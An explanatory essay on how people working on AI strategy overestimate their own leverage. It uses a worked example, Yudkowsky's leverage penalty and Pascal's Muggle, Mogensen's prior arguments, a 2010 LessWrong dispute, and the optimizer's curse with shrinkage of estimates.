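# Overestimating one's own leverage in AI strategy

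## What leverage means and how it can be overestimated

AI strategy is the work of deciding how to help the development of advanced AI go well, including which research to pursue, which laws to support, and which companies to join, found or oppose. Many of the people who do this work think that a bad outcome could mean human extinction, or a world in which a few people, or the AI systems themselves, hold power permanently. Anyone who thinks so has to judge their own *leverage*, which is how much one should expect a person's or group's choices to change an outcome, for better or worse, given the stakes. People often overestimate their leverage, and then take risks that only a much larger influence would justify.

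A simple expression captures the idea:

leverage = (p₊ − p₋) × S

Here p₊ is the chance that an action makes the outcome better, p₋ is the chance that it makes the outcome worse, and S is the stakes, meaning how much better the good outcome is than the bad one. This simplifies by treating the possible benefit and the possible harm as equally large. The two chances need not add up to one, because most actions make no difference to the outcome. Their sum, p₊ + p₋, is the chance that the person is *pivotal*, meaning that the outcome would differ if they acted differently. Someone with a 30% chance of making the outcome better and a 30% chance of making it worse has a 60% chance of being pivotal, which is extraordinarily high, but their leverage is zero because the two chances cancel out.

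### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a method for detecting when an AI system hides its aims from the people testing it. She could publish it, or she could keep it secret, recruit four colleagues, spend two years turning it into a tool, and then persuade the leading AI company to use it. Let 100 points stand for the difference between AI development going well and ending in catastrophe. She gives the secret project a 10% chance of deciding the outcome, with odds of nine to one that it helps if it does. So p₊ is 0.09, p₋ is 0.01, and the project's leverage is 8 points. She gives publication a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, with odds of seven to three that it helps if it does, so its leverage is only 0.4 points.

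Her estimate for the secret project can go wrong in four separate places.

She has overestimated the stakes by counting all 100 points, because her tool addresses only one route to catastrophe. Even if it works perfectly, a war or a seizure of power by people with obedient AI could still cause a catastrophe. If only 50 points depend on the problem she can solve, the value of the project falls to 4 points and that of publishing to 0.2. This error doesn't change the ranking of the two options, but it matters when she weighs the project against something outside the calculation, such as a promise to her employer or a law she would have to break.

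**The chance of being pivotal.** Two other groups turn out to be within a year of the same result, so the chance that her project changes the outcome is perhaps 2%, not 10%, and its leverage drops to 0.8 points. (Some writers would start far lower, with a *leverage penalty*, a prior probability that shrinks in proportion to the number of lives a person thinks they can affect.) This chance depends a good deal on how the problem is structured, as well as on skill and effort. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). In his example, ten companies have equally capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, the world is hardly safer, because a hostile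 state will steal from one of the other seven, so an engineer guarding against theft has little leverage. The same engineer would have quite a lot guarding against sabotage, because three companies whose models are impossible to sabotage would give the world three reliable suppliers of AI where it might have had none.

The researcher assumed that a safety tool would almost certainly help. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can be so sure. A promising technique may draw people away from a different approach that would have worked, or lead a company to believe it has solved a problem when it hasn't. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the odds of good safety work helping might be 60 to 40 over a few decades and more like 51 to 49 over the whole future. Karnofsky accepted that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for modest aims. For aims as large as those that draw most people into AI, he thought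 even 51 to 49 was too confident and put the figure at "50+ε%".

That disagreement makes a large difference in the expression above, because only the gap between the two chances counts. Odds of 90 to 10 leave 80% of the pivotal chance as net benefit, odds of 60 to 40 leave 20%, and odds of 51 to 49 leave 2%. The secret project is therefore worth 0.2 points at 60 to 40 and 0.02 at 51 to 49. Luc Brinkman's co-authored post *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) paraphrases Karnofsky as believing in a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The 49% figure would follow only if his actions were certain to matter, and Wiblin had just remarked that most such work probably does not.

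A single overlooked argument can also reverse the direction of a project's impact. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn, rather than merely adjust, one's conclusions about where to direct effort. Karnofsky still expects that if everyone in the field doubled their efforts, the odds of a good result would be better than 51 to 49, since individual errors partly cancel out. But a researcher cannot assume that her own project has the same odds as the field.

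**Control over what follows.** The plan needs the company to adopt the tool as designed and act on what the tool finds, and other people make those decisions. If they decide the right way half the time, half of the good cases produce no benefit, so p₊ falls from 0.012 to 0.006. The bad cases don't depend on their cooperation, so p₋ stays at 0.008. The project's leverage is then −0.1 points, and publishing, at 0.2, is the better choice.

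80,000 Hours describes making a mistake of this kind in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. When the organisation was new, it promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, which was an easy way to get publicity. It thought the option was good but was not confident that it was the best. It has since spent years saying that most people should not earn to give, but people still associate it with the idea. The organisation had influence over a small movement at the start, but much less over what people later remembered.

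The numbers in the example are invented, and more favorable ones would have left the project with a positive value. But none of the corrections was extreme. Dividing the stakes by two, the chance of being pivotal by five and the net direction by four reduced 8 points to 0.2, even before accounting for control.

### Compared with what?

Several of these mistakes come from measuring impact against the wrong baseline. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* illustrates this with a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR on an injured person. The patient survives but has permanent spinal damage. The paramedics would have saved the patient without causing that damage, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal damage,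 not the saved life.

Even people who try to make this comparison can easily get it wrong, because they have to imagine how everyone else would respond if they acted differently. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on a distribution of bed nets, and the Gates Foundation then adds $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something else. If the Against Malaria Foundation hadn't contributed, that $400,000 would have gone elsewhere, so the comparison has to include that change too. In the researcher's case, the tool would still be built without her secret project, because two other groups are close to building it. It might even be built sooner, if the rumour of her project would otherwise lead one of those groups to give up.

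People's counterfactual impacts also need not add up to their combined impact. If the researcher, her funder and her best engineer are each indispensable, each can truthfully say that the project would have failed without them. But they are wrong if they each conclude that they deserve sole credit for the result.

One can also compare one's own attempt with similar attempts by other people. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less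 than seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, which was as optimistic as the others. The team carried on and finished the textbook eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of guessing the *inside view*, which judges a case by its own details. The *outside view* judges it by how similar cases have usually turned out. Kahneman advises starting from the record of similar cases and then adjusting for what is special about one's own. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios, and to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. People in AI strategy have better grounds than most for thinking their problem unique, and the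 outside view is harder for them to apply because there is no record of past transitions to advanced AI. But many small teams have expected a large company to adopt their tool, and the researcher could start with those cases.

### Miscalculation, motivated reasoning and grandiosity

The same inflated estimate can have different causes. The researcher may have made an honest miscalculation because she had never heard of the two other groups. The test is whether she lowers her estimate when someone tells her about them.

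Perhaps she had read their drafts and dismissed them for reasons she would have picked apart had they counted against her own project. That would be *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning influenced partly by what one wants to conclude. The other groups' work might still be poor, but her confidence would no longer be good evidence of that, for her or for anyone else.

*Grandiosity*, used here in a non-clinical sense, is a belief in one's own importance that exceeds the evidence for it. It concerns the person more than the project, so it tends to survive the project's failure. If a grandiose researcher is told that others will have the tool within a year, she finds another reason why the outcome depends on her. A high estimate of one's own leverage is not grandiose if the evidence supports it, so nobody can identify grandiosity from the size of a claim alone. The causes of overestimation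 also mix, because people are less likely to recheck their arithmetic when an honest mistake has produced a flattering result.

### Why the error comes easily in AI strategy

With stakes this high, small errors in probability produce large errors in estimated leverage. If eight billion lives are at stake, misjudging the net chance of helping by one in a million changes the estimate of expected lives saved by 8,000. Hardly anyone can tell by reflection whether their chance of changing the outcome is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

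The field's history is also part of why people overestimate their leverage. For many years, at most a few hundred people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, and any of them could say with some truth that if they did not take up a problem, nobody would. The field has since grown a good deal, but the habit of assuming that nobody else will take up a problem can persist.

Overestimates of leverage are also hard to correct because feedback is poor. Kahneman's team eventually learned that the project it had expected to take two years took eight. Someone working to prevent a catastrophe that may or may not arrive in ten years won't get such feedback in time to use it, and the absence of a catastrophe would not show whose work prevented it. People in the field also disagree about what to measure in the meantime. Brinkman's post uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that win users,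 citations and funding while doing nothing for safety, or making matters worse, without the people involved noticing. Unlike a company that sells something nobody wants, which runs out of money, such a project can keep looking successful to everyone its founders know. 80,000 Hours considers policy and strategy for transformative AI perhaps the riskiest area it recommends for accidental harm, partly because success is so hard to measure and partly because the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

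### Why large influence is not absurd

High estimates of leverage can still be right. A small number of organisations do most of the work at the frontier of AI, and a choice made inside one of them can have effects far beyond it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, of which industry produced 87, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. The list is a curated selection rather than a census, but it still shows clear concentration.

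Computing power is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia AI chip. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million, so the five would have had just over a third of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* makes the same point, but adds that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

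A company's leverage is not the same as its employees' leverage, though, and even the company's depends on others. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that the most reckless developer might determine the outcome whatever Anthropic did. Karnofsky agreed that this could well be true if no other company adopted Anthropic's precautions. He hoped Anthropic could make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, or reveal information that would persuade governments to act. In his view, a person at such a company can matter a great deal, mostly through decisions that people elsewhere will make.

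### From the estimate to the plan

An inflated estimate of leverage does harm when it seems to justify drastic plans. At 8 points, the researcher could talk herself into two years of concealment and a few broken promises. People with higher estimates have contemplated a *pivotal act*, a single large action, usually using advanced AI, meant to remove the danger from all other AI projects. Plans like these tend to require secrecy. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that the AI safety community uses power-seeking strategies, such as withholding research and model weights, more than comparable advocacy groups do, partly because it focuses on results and feels a sense of urgency. Secrecy hides the plan from the people most likely to spot the mistake. The two other groups cannot tell the researcher that they are a year from the same result, because they do not know she is working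 on it. With only her own reasoning to rely on, she is more likely to be persuaded by a *galaxy-brained argument*, a long, clever argument for an extreme conclusion, of a form that could support almost any conclusion. The checks that might still work are those that don't depend on her noticing the error, such as rules she adopted before the project began or a board with the power to refuse her. These checks will sometimes also stop a person whose high estimate was correct.

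## How unlikely it is that one person is pivotal

The researcher with the secret detection tool estimated her chance of being pivotal first at 10% and then at 2%, both times by looking at her own project. She could instead treat herself as a random draw from everyone who has ever lived or will live, and ask how many of them could be in the position she thinks she is in. That gives a starting figure far below 2%, and she then has to ask whether her evidence is strong enough to raise it.

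### Why few people can decide the fate of many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that hardly anyone can be in a unique position to affect a vast number of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, worked out the implications in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

The argument is a matter of counting. Suppose that at most ten events largely settle how any one person's life goes, and that someone is responsible for an event only if it depended on no more than ten people's decisions, theirs among them. Each person's fate then lies with at most 10 × 10 = 100 people. In a population of N, there are at most 100 × N ties between a person and somebody responsible for their fate. Anyone who decides the fate of X people takes up X of those ties, so at most 100 × N / X people can be in that position. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most

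100 / X

The 100 depends on how strictly one defines responsibility. The important point is that the chance falls in proportion to X. This is the reasoning behind what Yudkowsky named the leverage penalty. The penalty applies to the *prior*, the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence for it.

Multiplying this chance by the number of lives cancels X. Before any evidence comes in, a claim to decide the fate of a trillion people therefore has the same expected importance as a claim to decide the fate of a thousand. In the expression (p₊ − p₋) × S, a larger S brings a smaller chance of being pivotal, so nobody can make their work more important just by imagining a bigger future. The count includes people who ruin X lives as well as people who save them, so it limits the sum p₊ + p₋ but doesn't show which of the two is larger.

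Yudkowsky wanted a rule like this because of a puzzle he posed in 2007, in *Pascal’s Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill an unimaginable number of people, using powers from outside our universe. (In the 2013 version he offers to save them instead.) The usual way to handle such stories is to give complicated ones a lower prior. Each extra binary digit needed to describe the story halves the prior, so twenty extra digits reduce it by a factor of about a million. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and a story about a googolplex lives is hardly more complicated than a story about a thousand. If complexity were the only penalty, even a minute probability of saving that many lives would outweigh every ordinary consideration. A leverage penalty prevents this because it grows as fast as the number of lives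 does.

### Overcoming a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸

Yudkowsky then applies the penalty to the human race. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If the future goes well and there are no aliens, he supposes that the galaxies within reach could support something like 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. (This is a very loose figure, which he copies from the number of atoms in those galaxies.) The people responsible now number 10¹¹ instead of ten, so the prior that they hold the fate of all those future lives is roughly

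10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

Ordinary evidence can overcome a prior as low as 10⁻⁶⁸. One bit of evidence is an observation twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, and it doubles the odds. Since 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, it takes 226 bits to bring a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ up to even odds. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so anyone who looks through a shuffled pack reasonably ends up believing that the cards are in an order that had a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸.

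Yudkowsky argues that looking around a room gives someone enough evidence to believe they are a human on Earth before any expansion into space, even though the prior probability of that is tiny. If history contains 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and only 10¹¹ of them belong to people in biological bodies on this planet, almost nobody else has experiences like theirs.

That depends on taking the experiences at face value. Future civilisations might run simulations of their ancestors, and the same view of the same room might occur in 10²⁰ simulations for every time it occurs in reality. Anyone having the experience would then have to divide their expected leverage by about 10²⁰. Yudkowsky accepts this but notes that the remaining leverage could still be large, and that one can accept the leverage penalty without believing in the simulations.

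### The 23 bits that separate one person from another

Everyone alive has the evidence that overcomes the 10⁻⁶⁸ probability. It supports the view that the present generation is in an unusual position, but it gives the researcher no reason to think she matters more than her rivals or anyone else alive.

A person needs further evidence to claim a higher chance of being pivotal than the base rate. Yudkowsky imagines that perhaps 10⁴ people in history will make a major contribution to a project that ends up saving the future. Out of 10¹¹ humans, that gives a prior of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, and it takes only about 23 bits of evidence to raise that to even odds.

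| Claim | Prior | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans so far hold the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 |
| One is among 10⁴ major contributors, out of 10¹¹ humans | 10⁻⁷ | 23 |
| One is the single most important of 10¹¹ humans | 10⁻¹¹ | 37 |
| One can save a googolplex lives | 1 in a googolplex | about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

Yudkowsky concludes that most of the improbability lies in being an early human, and that anyone who accepts that has little reason to object to the remaining 23 bits. His arithmetic is right, but the 23 bits are the part on which people's estimates can differ, and evidence for them is harder to get than he suggests.

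His example of evidence is the experience of clicking the donate button on a charity's website. This shows that someone is a donor, but not that the charity's project will succeed, which was also part of the claim. Suppose a million people contribute substantially to projects of this kind, and 10,000 of them happen to back the one that works. Contributing then raises a person's chance of being one of those 10,000 from one in ten million to one in a hundred, which accounts for nearly 17 of the 23 bits. The rest would have to come from evidence that this project, unlike the others, will succeed, and people are much more likely to fool themselves about that than about whether they made a donation.

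A major contributor is also not necessarily pivotal, since a project with 10⁴ major contributors might have succeeded without any particular one of them. To claim that the outcome would have been different without her, the researcher needs evidence about who would have replaced her, which her own contribution cannot provide. Yudkowsky thought it was probably a bad idea to apply his calculation to actual charities.

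### Pascal's Muggle

A penalty on large claims can also be too strong. In Yudkowsky's story, a man turns down the stranger's offer because he puts the chance of being able to save a googolplex lives at one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky, and the man still refuses. He would need around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to change his mind, more than any human could take in. However impressive the display, he would always think it more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake it. Yudkowsky calls him Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

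A few days later a colleague shows the man some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He works out that, if they are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and everyone on Earth would be able to affect a googolplex lives. His prior rules out his having that much influence, so he decides that the equations must be wrong, even though they fit the data.

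One way out is for the man to hand over the five dollars while still thinking that the stranger is almost certainly lying. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger's story is true than if it is false, seeing it raises the man's probability for the story from 1 in X to a billion in X. With X lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, whatever X is. His decision then depends on the strength of the evidence rather than on how much the stranger promises.

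Yudkowsky finds this a little too clever. If he saw the hole in the sky, he would decide that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny prior, since a well-calibrated person should almost never meet strong evidence for something they considered that improbable. He still keeps the leverage penalty and a complexity penalty because he knows of no better way to stop tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs from dominating every decision, but he describes the problem as wide open.

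Nobody in AI strategy claims to be saving a googolplex lives, and evidence can overcome the penalty at 10⁸⁰. A person can still make the Muggle's mistake at that scale by assigning a reasonable prior and then finding a reason to discount every piece of evidence against it.

### The class of people who think they matter

One such reason is that many people wrongly believe they are important, so anyone who feels important is probably one of them. Yudkowsky objects that this puts a person into an "inescapable reference class of self-deluded people", because a deluded person might also believe any argument they give for being an exception. A prior of one in a million, which evidence could otherwise easily overcome, then becomes permanent. He adds that the same reasoning would make people doubt that they are early humans, since early humans are a far smaller share of all humans who will ever live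 than important people are of early humans. He also doesn't believe that the only people who can save the world are people who cannot tell themselves apart from cranks.

He is right that nobody should treat the class as inescapable, but the comparison with early humans doesn't work. Unless there are a great many simulations, almost everyone who seems to be living on early Earth really is, so that experience is excellent evidence of being there. Feeling crucial to history is poor evidence of being crucial, because far more people believe they are than can possibly be right.

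Suppose that one person in a population of a million is critical to some outcome, and that 1,000 people, including that one, are convinced that they are. Each convinced person then has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Finding another persuasive argument doesn't improve those odds if the other 999 have equally persuasive arguments. But suppose a convinced person produces a result that outsiders have checked, and that the critical person would certainly produce such a result but only one in a hundred of the mistaken people could. About ten mistaken people would pass this test along with the critical person, so the chance of being right rises to about 9%. A second result of the same quality, independent of the first, raises it to about 91%.

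So a person can show that they don't belong in the class, but only with evidence that deluded people seldom have. Correct public predictions would be better evidence than introspection, and so would a technique that strangers adopt because it works. The researcher who keeps her tool secret for two years gives up the chance to collect either kind of evidence.

Yudkowsky's remark about cranks is an even weaker argument. It would be bad if the people who could save the world couldn't recognise themselves, but that isn't evidence that any of them can recognise themselves.

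### A random draw from everyone who will ever live

Another argument for a low prior doesn't require counting who is responsible for whom. It relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, Nick Bostrom's principle that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group. If m of the n people in the group have a certain property, each person's prior probability of having it should be m/n. Andreas Mogensen's *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) gives the example of a party with 20 guests, four of whom the host secretly admires. Each guest should start by assigning a 20% probability to being admired and a 5% probability to being the guest the host admires most.

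The philosopher William MacAskill applied this rule to influence over history. He argued that if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that people alive today are among the million most influential is 10⁶ / 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion.

Mogensen points out that this assumes we know the number of future people. If humanity might die out soon, we have to calculate m/n for each possible number of future people and average the results. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the expected value of N.

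Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90% chance that there will be a trillion trillion people. The expected number of people is still close to a trillion trillion, so 1 divided by the expected value of N is still about one in a million trillion. But if the present generation is the last, a person has a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of this case gives one in 77,000, so the expected value of 1/N is at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure, and almost all of it comes from the small chance of a short future.

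MacAskill's number holds for the claim he stated, that people today are among the most influential ever in a civilisation that will spread to the stars. Mogensen replies that people who call this period the hinge of history, such as the philosopher Derek Parfit, usually mean that humanity's survival is in doubt. A definition that assumes humanity survives leaves out the danger they had in mind.

The self-sampling prior also doesn't account for when a person lives. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, so there is some reason to expect influential people to cluster near the beginning. If a trillion trillion people ever live, and even half of the million most influential are among the first 100 billion, then anyone who knows they are that early has a one in 200,000 chance of being one of the million.

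These corrections make it much more plausible that the present generation is influential, but they do little to support a person's claim to stand out within it. With Mogensen's 10% chance of extinction, the prior of being among the 10⁴ most influential people is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, very close to the one in ten million that follows from Yudkowsky's figures. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since the 10% was only an example. The researcher still needs about 23 bits of evidence to reach even odds.

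### The 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's own chances

In 2010, users of LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky had founded, argued over how likely he was to be pivotal. He was then working on "Friendly AI", his term for a highly capable AI designed to be safe and to benefit humanity. He had said that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would become responsible for getting the planet to safety and another would look for someone able to replace him, though he did not yet know of anyone suitable. A graduate student in mathematics, posting as multifoliaterose, objected to this in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). The student thought such remarks drove away people who might have helped, because outsiders could not check whether the remarks were true.

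The argument continued in the comments on a second post by the same critic, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010). One commenter laid out the reasoning behind a claim like Yudkowsky's in nine steps, beginning with the danger to the world and the possibility of Friendly AI. The commenter pointed out that only one of the premises, that Yudkowsky's work contributed to Friendly AI, was about him. The critic agreed with most of this but warned against giving too much credit to one person, whose work also depends on teachers, farmers and plumbers. Hanson's count also accounts for this, because the more people an outcome depends on, the less of the responsibility belongs to any one of them.

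A critic told Yudkowsky that his chance of playing a critical role in the Friendly AI project he was working on was less than 10⁻⁹. Yudkowsky asked what the critic knew about Friendly AI that he himself didn't. He also objected to treating certain conclusions about oneself as forbidden and then inferring facts about the world from that prohibition.

Another commenter tried to check the 10⁻⁹ figure by splitting it into two factors. The first was the chance that anyone would build human-level AI fairly soon, which the commenter put at 80% but was willing to lower to 1%. For the second, they assumed ten critical roles, assigned at random among everyone who might plausibly work on Friendly AI. Even with the 1% estimate, reaching 10⁻⁹ would require 10⁸ candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky. The commenter estimated that 3.3 million people worked in all computing and mathematical occupations,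 and that perhaps one in a hundred of them had heard of the idea of Friendly AI.

This was a good way to test the estimate, because it showed what the critic would have to believe. But, as the critic replied, it assumed that Friendly AI would arrive before the unfriendly kind. If the chance of that is also 1%, then 33,000 candidates give Yudkowsky a chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, still well above the critic's limit. With all 3.3 million as candidates, it is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit. It was also doubtful to assign the roles at random. Yudkowsky was already doing the work, which should raise his chance, but the critic thought research ability varied enormously and the most able people had not yet entered the field.

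The commenter went too far in claiming that two people could disagree by more than a couple of orders of magnitude only if one of them lacked crucial information, had made a mathematical error or did not know how to estimate probabilities. When an estimate is the product of several uncertain factors, modest disagreements about each factor can multiply into a very large disagreement about the result.

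The critic was too confident in the 10⁻⁹ estimate. Someone defended it by saying that three independent one-in-a-thousand events might all have to go right. The multiplication is correct, but the critic would have to be nearly certain that success required such a series. A different commenter offered a rough model in which Yudkowsky's chance was one in 10,000, and noted that anyone who gives that model even a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the 10⁻⁹, ends up at about one in 100,000. To stay below 10⁻⁹, the critic would have to give that model less than a one in 100,000 chance of being right.

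The critic replied that this kind of reasoning could justify nearly anything. That is partly fair, since no argument supported the 10%, and anyone can invent a more flattering model and insist that it deserves some weight. The proper response is to argue about how much weight it deserves. Giving the friendlier model one chance in 1,000 would still yield about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the critic's limit.

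The claim was also unclear. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, written that October, the critic explained that the claim covered only an attempt by Yudkowsky and at most a dozen others to build, on their own, a Friendly AI that would rapidly improve itself. It did not cover his advocacy or contacts, which the critic thought might be highly significant. The critic regretted stating the claim so loosely and giving the number before the reasons for it.

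Yudkowsky was right that a conclusion can be true however grandiose it sounds. But he answered the critic's number with a challenge instead of his own estimate, so nobody could see which factor they disagreed about. His remark about the meteorite was weak evidence that nobody could replace him, because it was based on whom he knew at a time when very few people had tried the work and nobody had searched widely for others who could do it. Even if he was irreplaceable, his chance of being pivotal through the project could be no higher than the project's chance of affecting the outcome.

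## Why careful impact estimates come out too high

The researcher with the secret detection tool could overestimate her leverage even if she wanted nothing for herself. Suppose she lists ten plans and estimates the value of each as carefully as she can, with no tendency to guess high. If she picks the plan with the highest estimate, she should still expect it to do worse than she estimated.

### The optimizer's curse

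*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose all ten plans are really worth 1 point on the 100-point scale used earlier, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. About two-thirds of her estimates will then fall between 0 and 2. The top-ranked plan will almost always be one she has overrated. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 points too high, so she will pick a plan that seems to be worth about 2.5 points but is really worth 1.

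Each of her ten estimates was unbiased, but choosing the highest introduces a bias that grows with the number of options. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. A funder who picks the best-looking of a hundred equally good proposals will overrate it by about 2.5 standard deviations. People in AI strategy are supposed to search widely for the plan with the most leverage, but a wider search makes the winning plan's estimate less trustworthy.

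The plans don't have to be equally good for this to happen. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The favourite is the plan with the highest estimate, and the best plan is the one with the highest true value. The favourite's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. So her overestimate of the favourite is at least as large as her error about the best plan. That error averages zero, so the overestimate averages zero or more.

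The curse weakens when the plans differ a lot, because the best plan is then more likely to get the highest estimate. But it weakens less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, they originally put the average overestimate at 0.22 standard deviations. Their *Correction* (2007) fixed a mistake in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54.

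The bias from picking the highest-rated plan is also weaker when all the plans share the same errors. If a researcher comparing ten plans is wrong about when advanced AI will arrive, the mistake won't raise one plan above the others, but it may still make all ten estimates too high.

The curse also favours speculative plans over well-tested ones. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects, 15 grounded and 15 speculative. Both groups' true effects came from the same distribution, but the errors for the speculative projects were four times as large. A speculative project came top 93% of the time, usually wrongly. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative projects. As titotal points out, ranking projects by gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem, because gut feelings contain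 errors too.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the average

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for things of its kind, moving rougher estimates further. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), using the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate as an example. The site treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70.

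A project doesn't come with a number of reviews, so the calculation needs some other measure of how rough the estimate is. Let x be the estimate and s the standard deviation of its error. Let m be the average true value of comparable projects and τ the standard deviation of their true values. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, then

adjusted estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (x − m)

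Karnofsky had asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics.

Suppose that comparable safety projects average 0 points, because about as many do harm as do good, and that their true values have a standard deviation of 1. The researcher's first estimate for the secret project was 8 points. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the fraction in brackets is 1/5 and the adjusted estimate is 1.6. If the standard deviation of the error is 8, the fraction is 1/65 and the adjusted estimate is 0.12. Her estimate for publishing was 0.4, but she understands publishing much better. If the error there has a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimate shrinks only to 0.38, which makes publishing the better choice in the second case.

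Karnofsky responded to Pascal's Mugging with the case where the error is as large as the estimate. With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of X shrinks to X / (X² + 1), which is just under 1/X for large X. A claim of 80 points is then worth less than a claim of 8. This discount is harsher than the leverage penalty, under which the two claims would start out with the same expected value. It assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim, which is reasonable when someone has made up the number.

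Karnofsky also warned against discounts that only look conservative. The researcher might cut her 8 points by 90%, feel very humble, and still prefer the secret project at 0.8 to publishing at 0.4. But if her error is as large as her estimate, the right discount is over 98%. The right size depends on how rough the estimate is and how much comparable projects really differ.

She can reduce the discount by finding independent evidence. If four independent estimates each come out at 8 with an error of 8, their average has an error of 4, and the adjusted figure rises from 0.12 to 0.47. Four estimates from colleagues who rely on her description of the project would raise it much less, because they would share her mistakes.

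If the two spreads are right, shrinkage removes the curse completely. In titotal's simulation, the adjusted estimate of the winning project was as likely to be too low as too high. Outside a simulation, nobody observes true values or errors directly, so people have to guess both spreads, which introduces new errors. Karnofsky thought people could rarely do the calculation well for real charities. He used it mainly to justify rules of thumb, such as demanding more evidence for bigger commitments.

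### When a large estimate deserves belief

Someone who claims great leverage can best reply that the formula assumes the wrong kind of prior. Under a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that a very high estimate is almost certainly a mistake. But the effects of projects may follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which most projects achieve little and a few achieve an enormous amount. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post, saying that in the mugging case the right prior was neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a scale of orders of magnitude). Karnofsky answered that he found the log-normal a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it.

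Heavy tails do occur in practice. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that typically tested a new feature on about 20 million users. Most features made almost no difference, and a few outliers accounted for a large share of the gains. A prior fitted to that pattern shrinks small improvements almost to nothing, because they are probably luck, but hardly shrinks outliers. A normal prior shrinks every result by the same proportion, so it badly underestimates the outliers.

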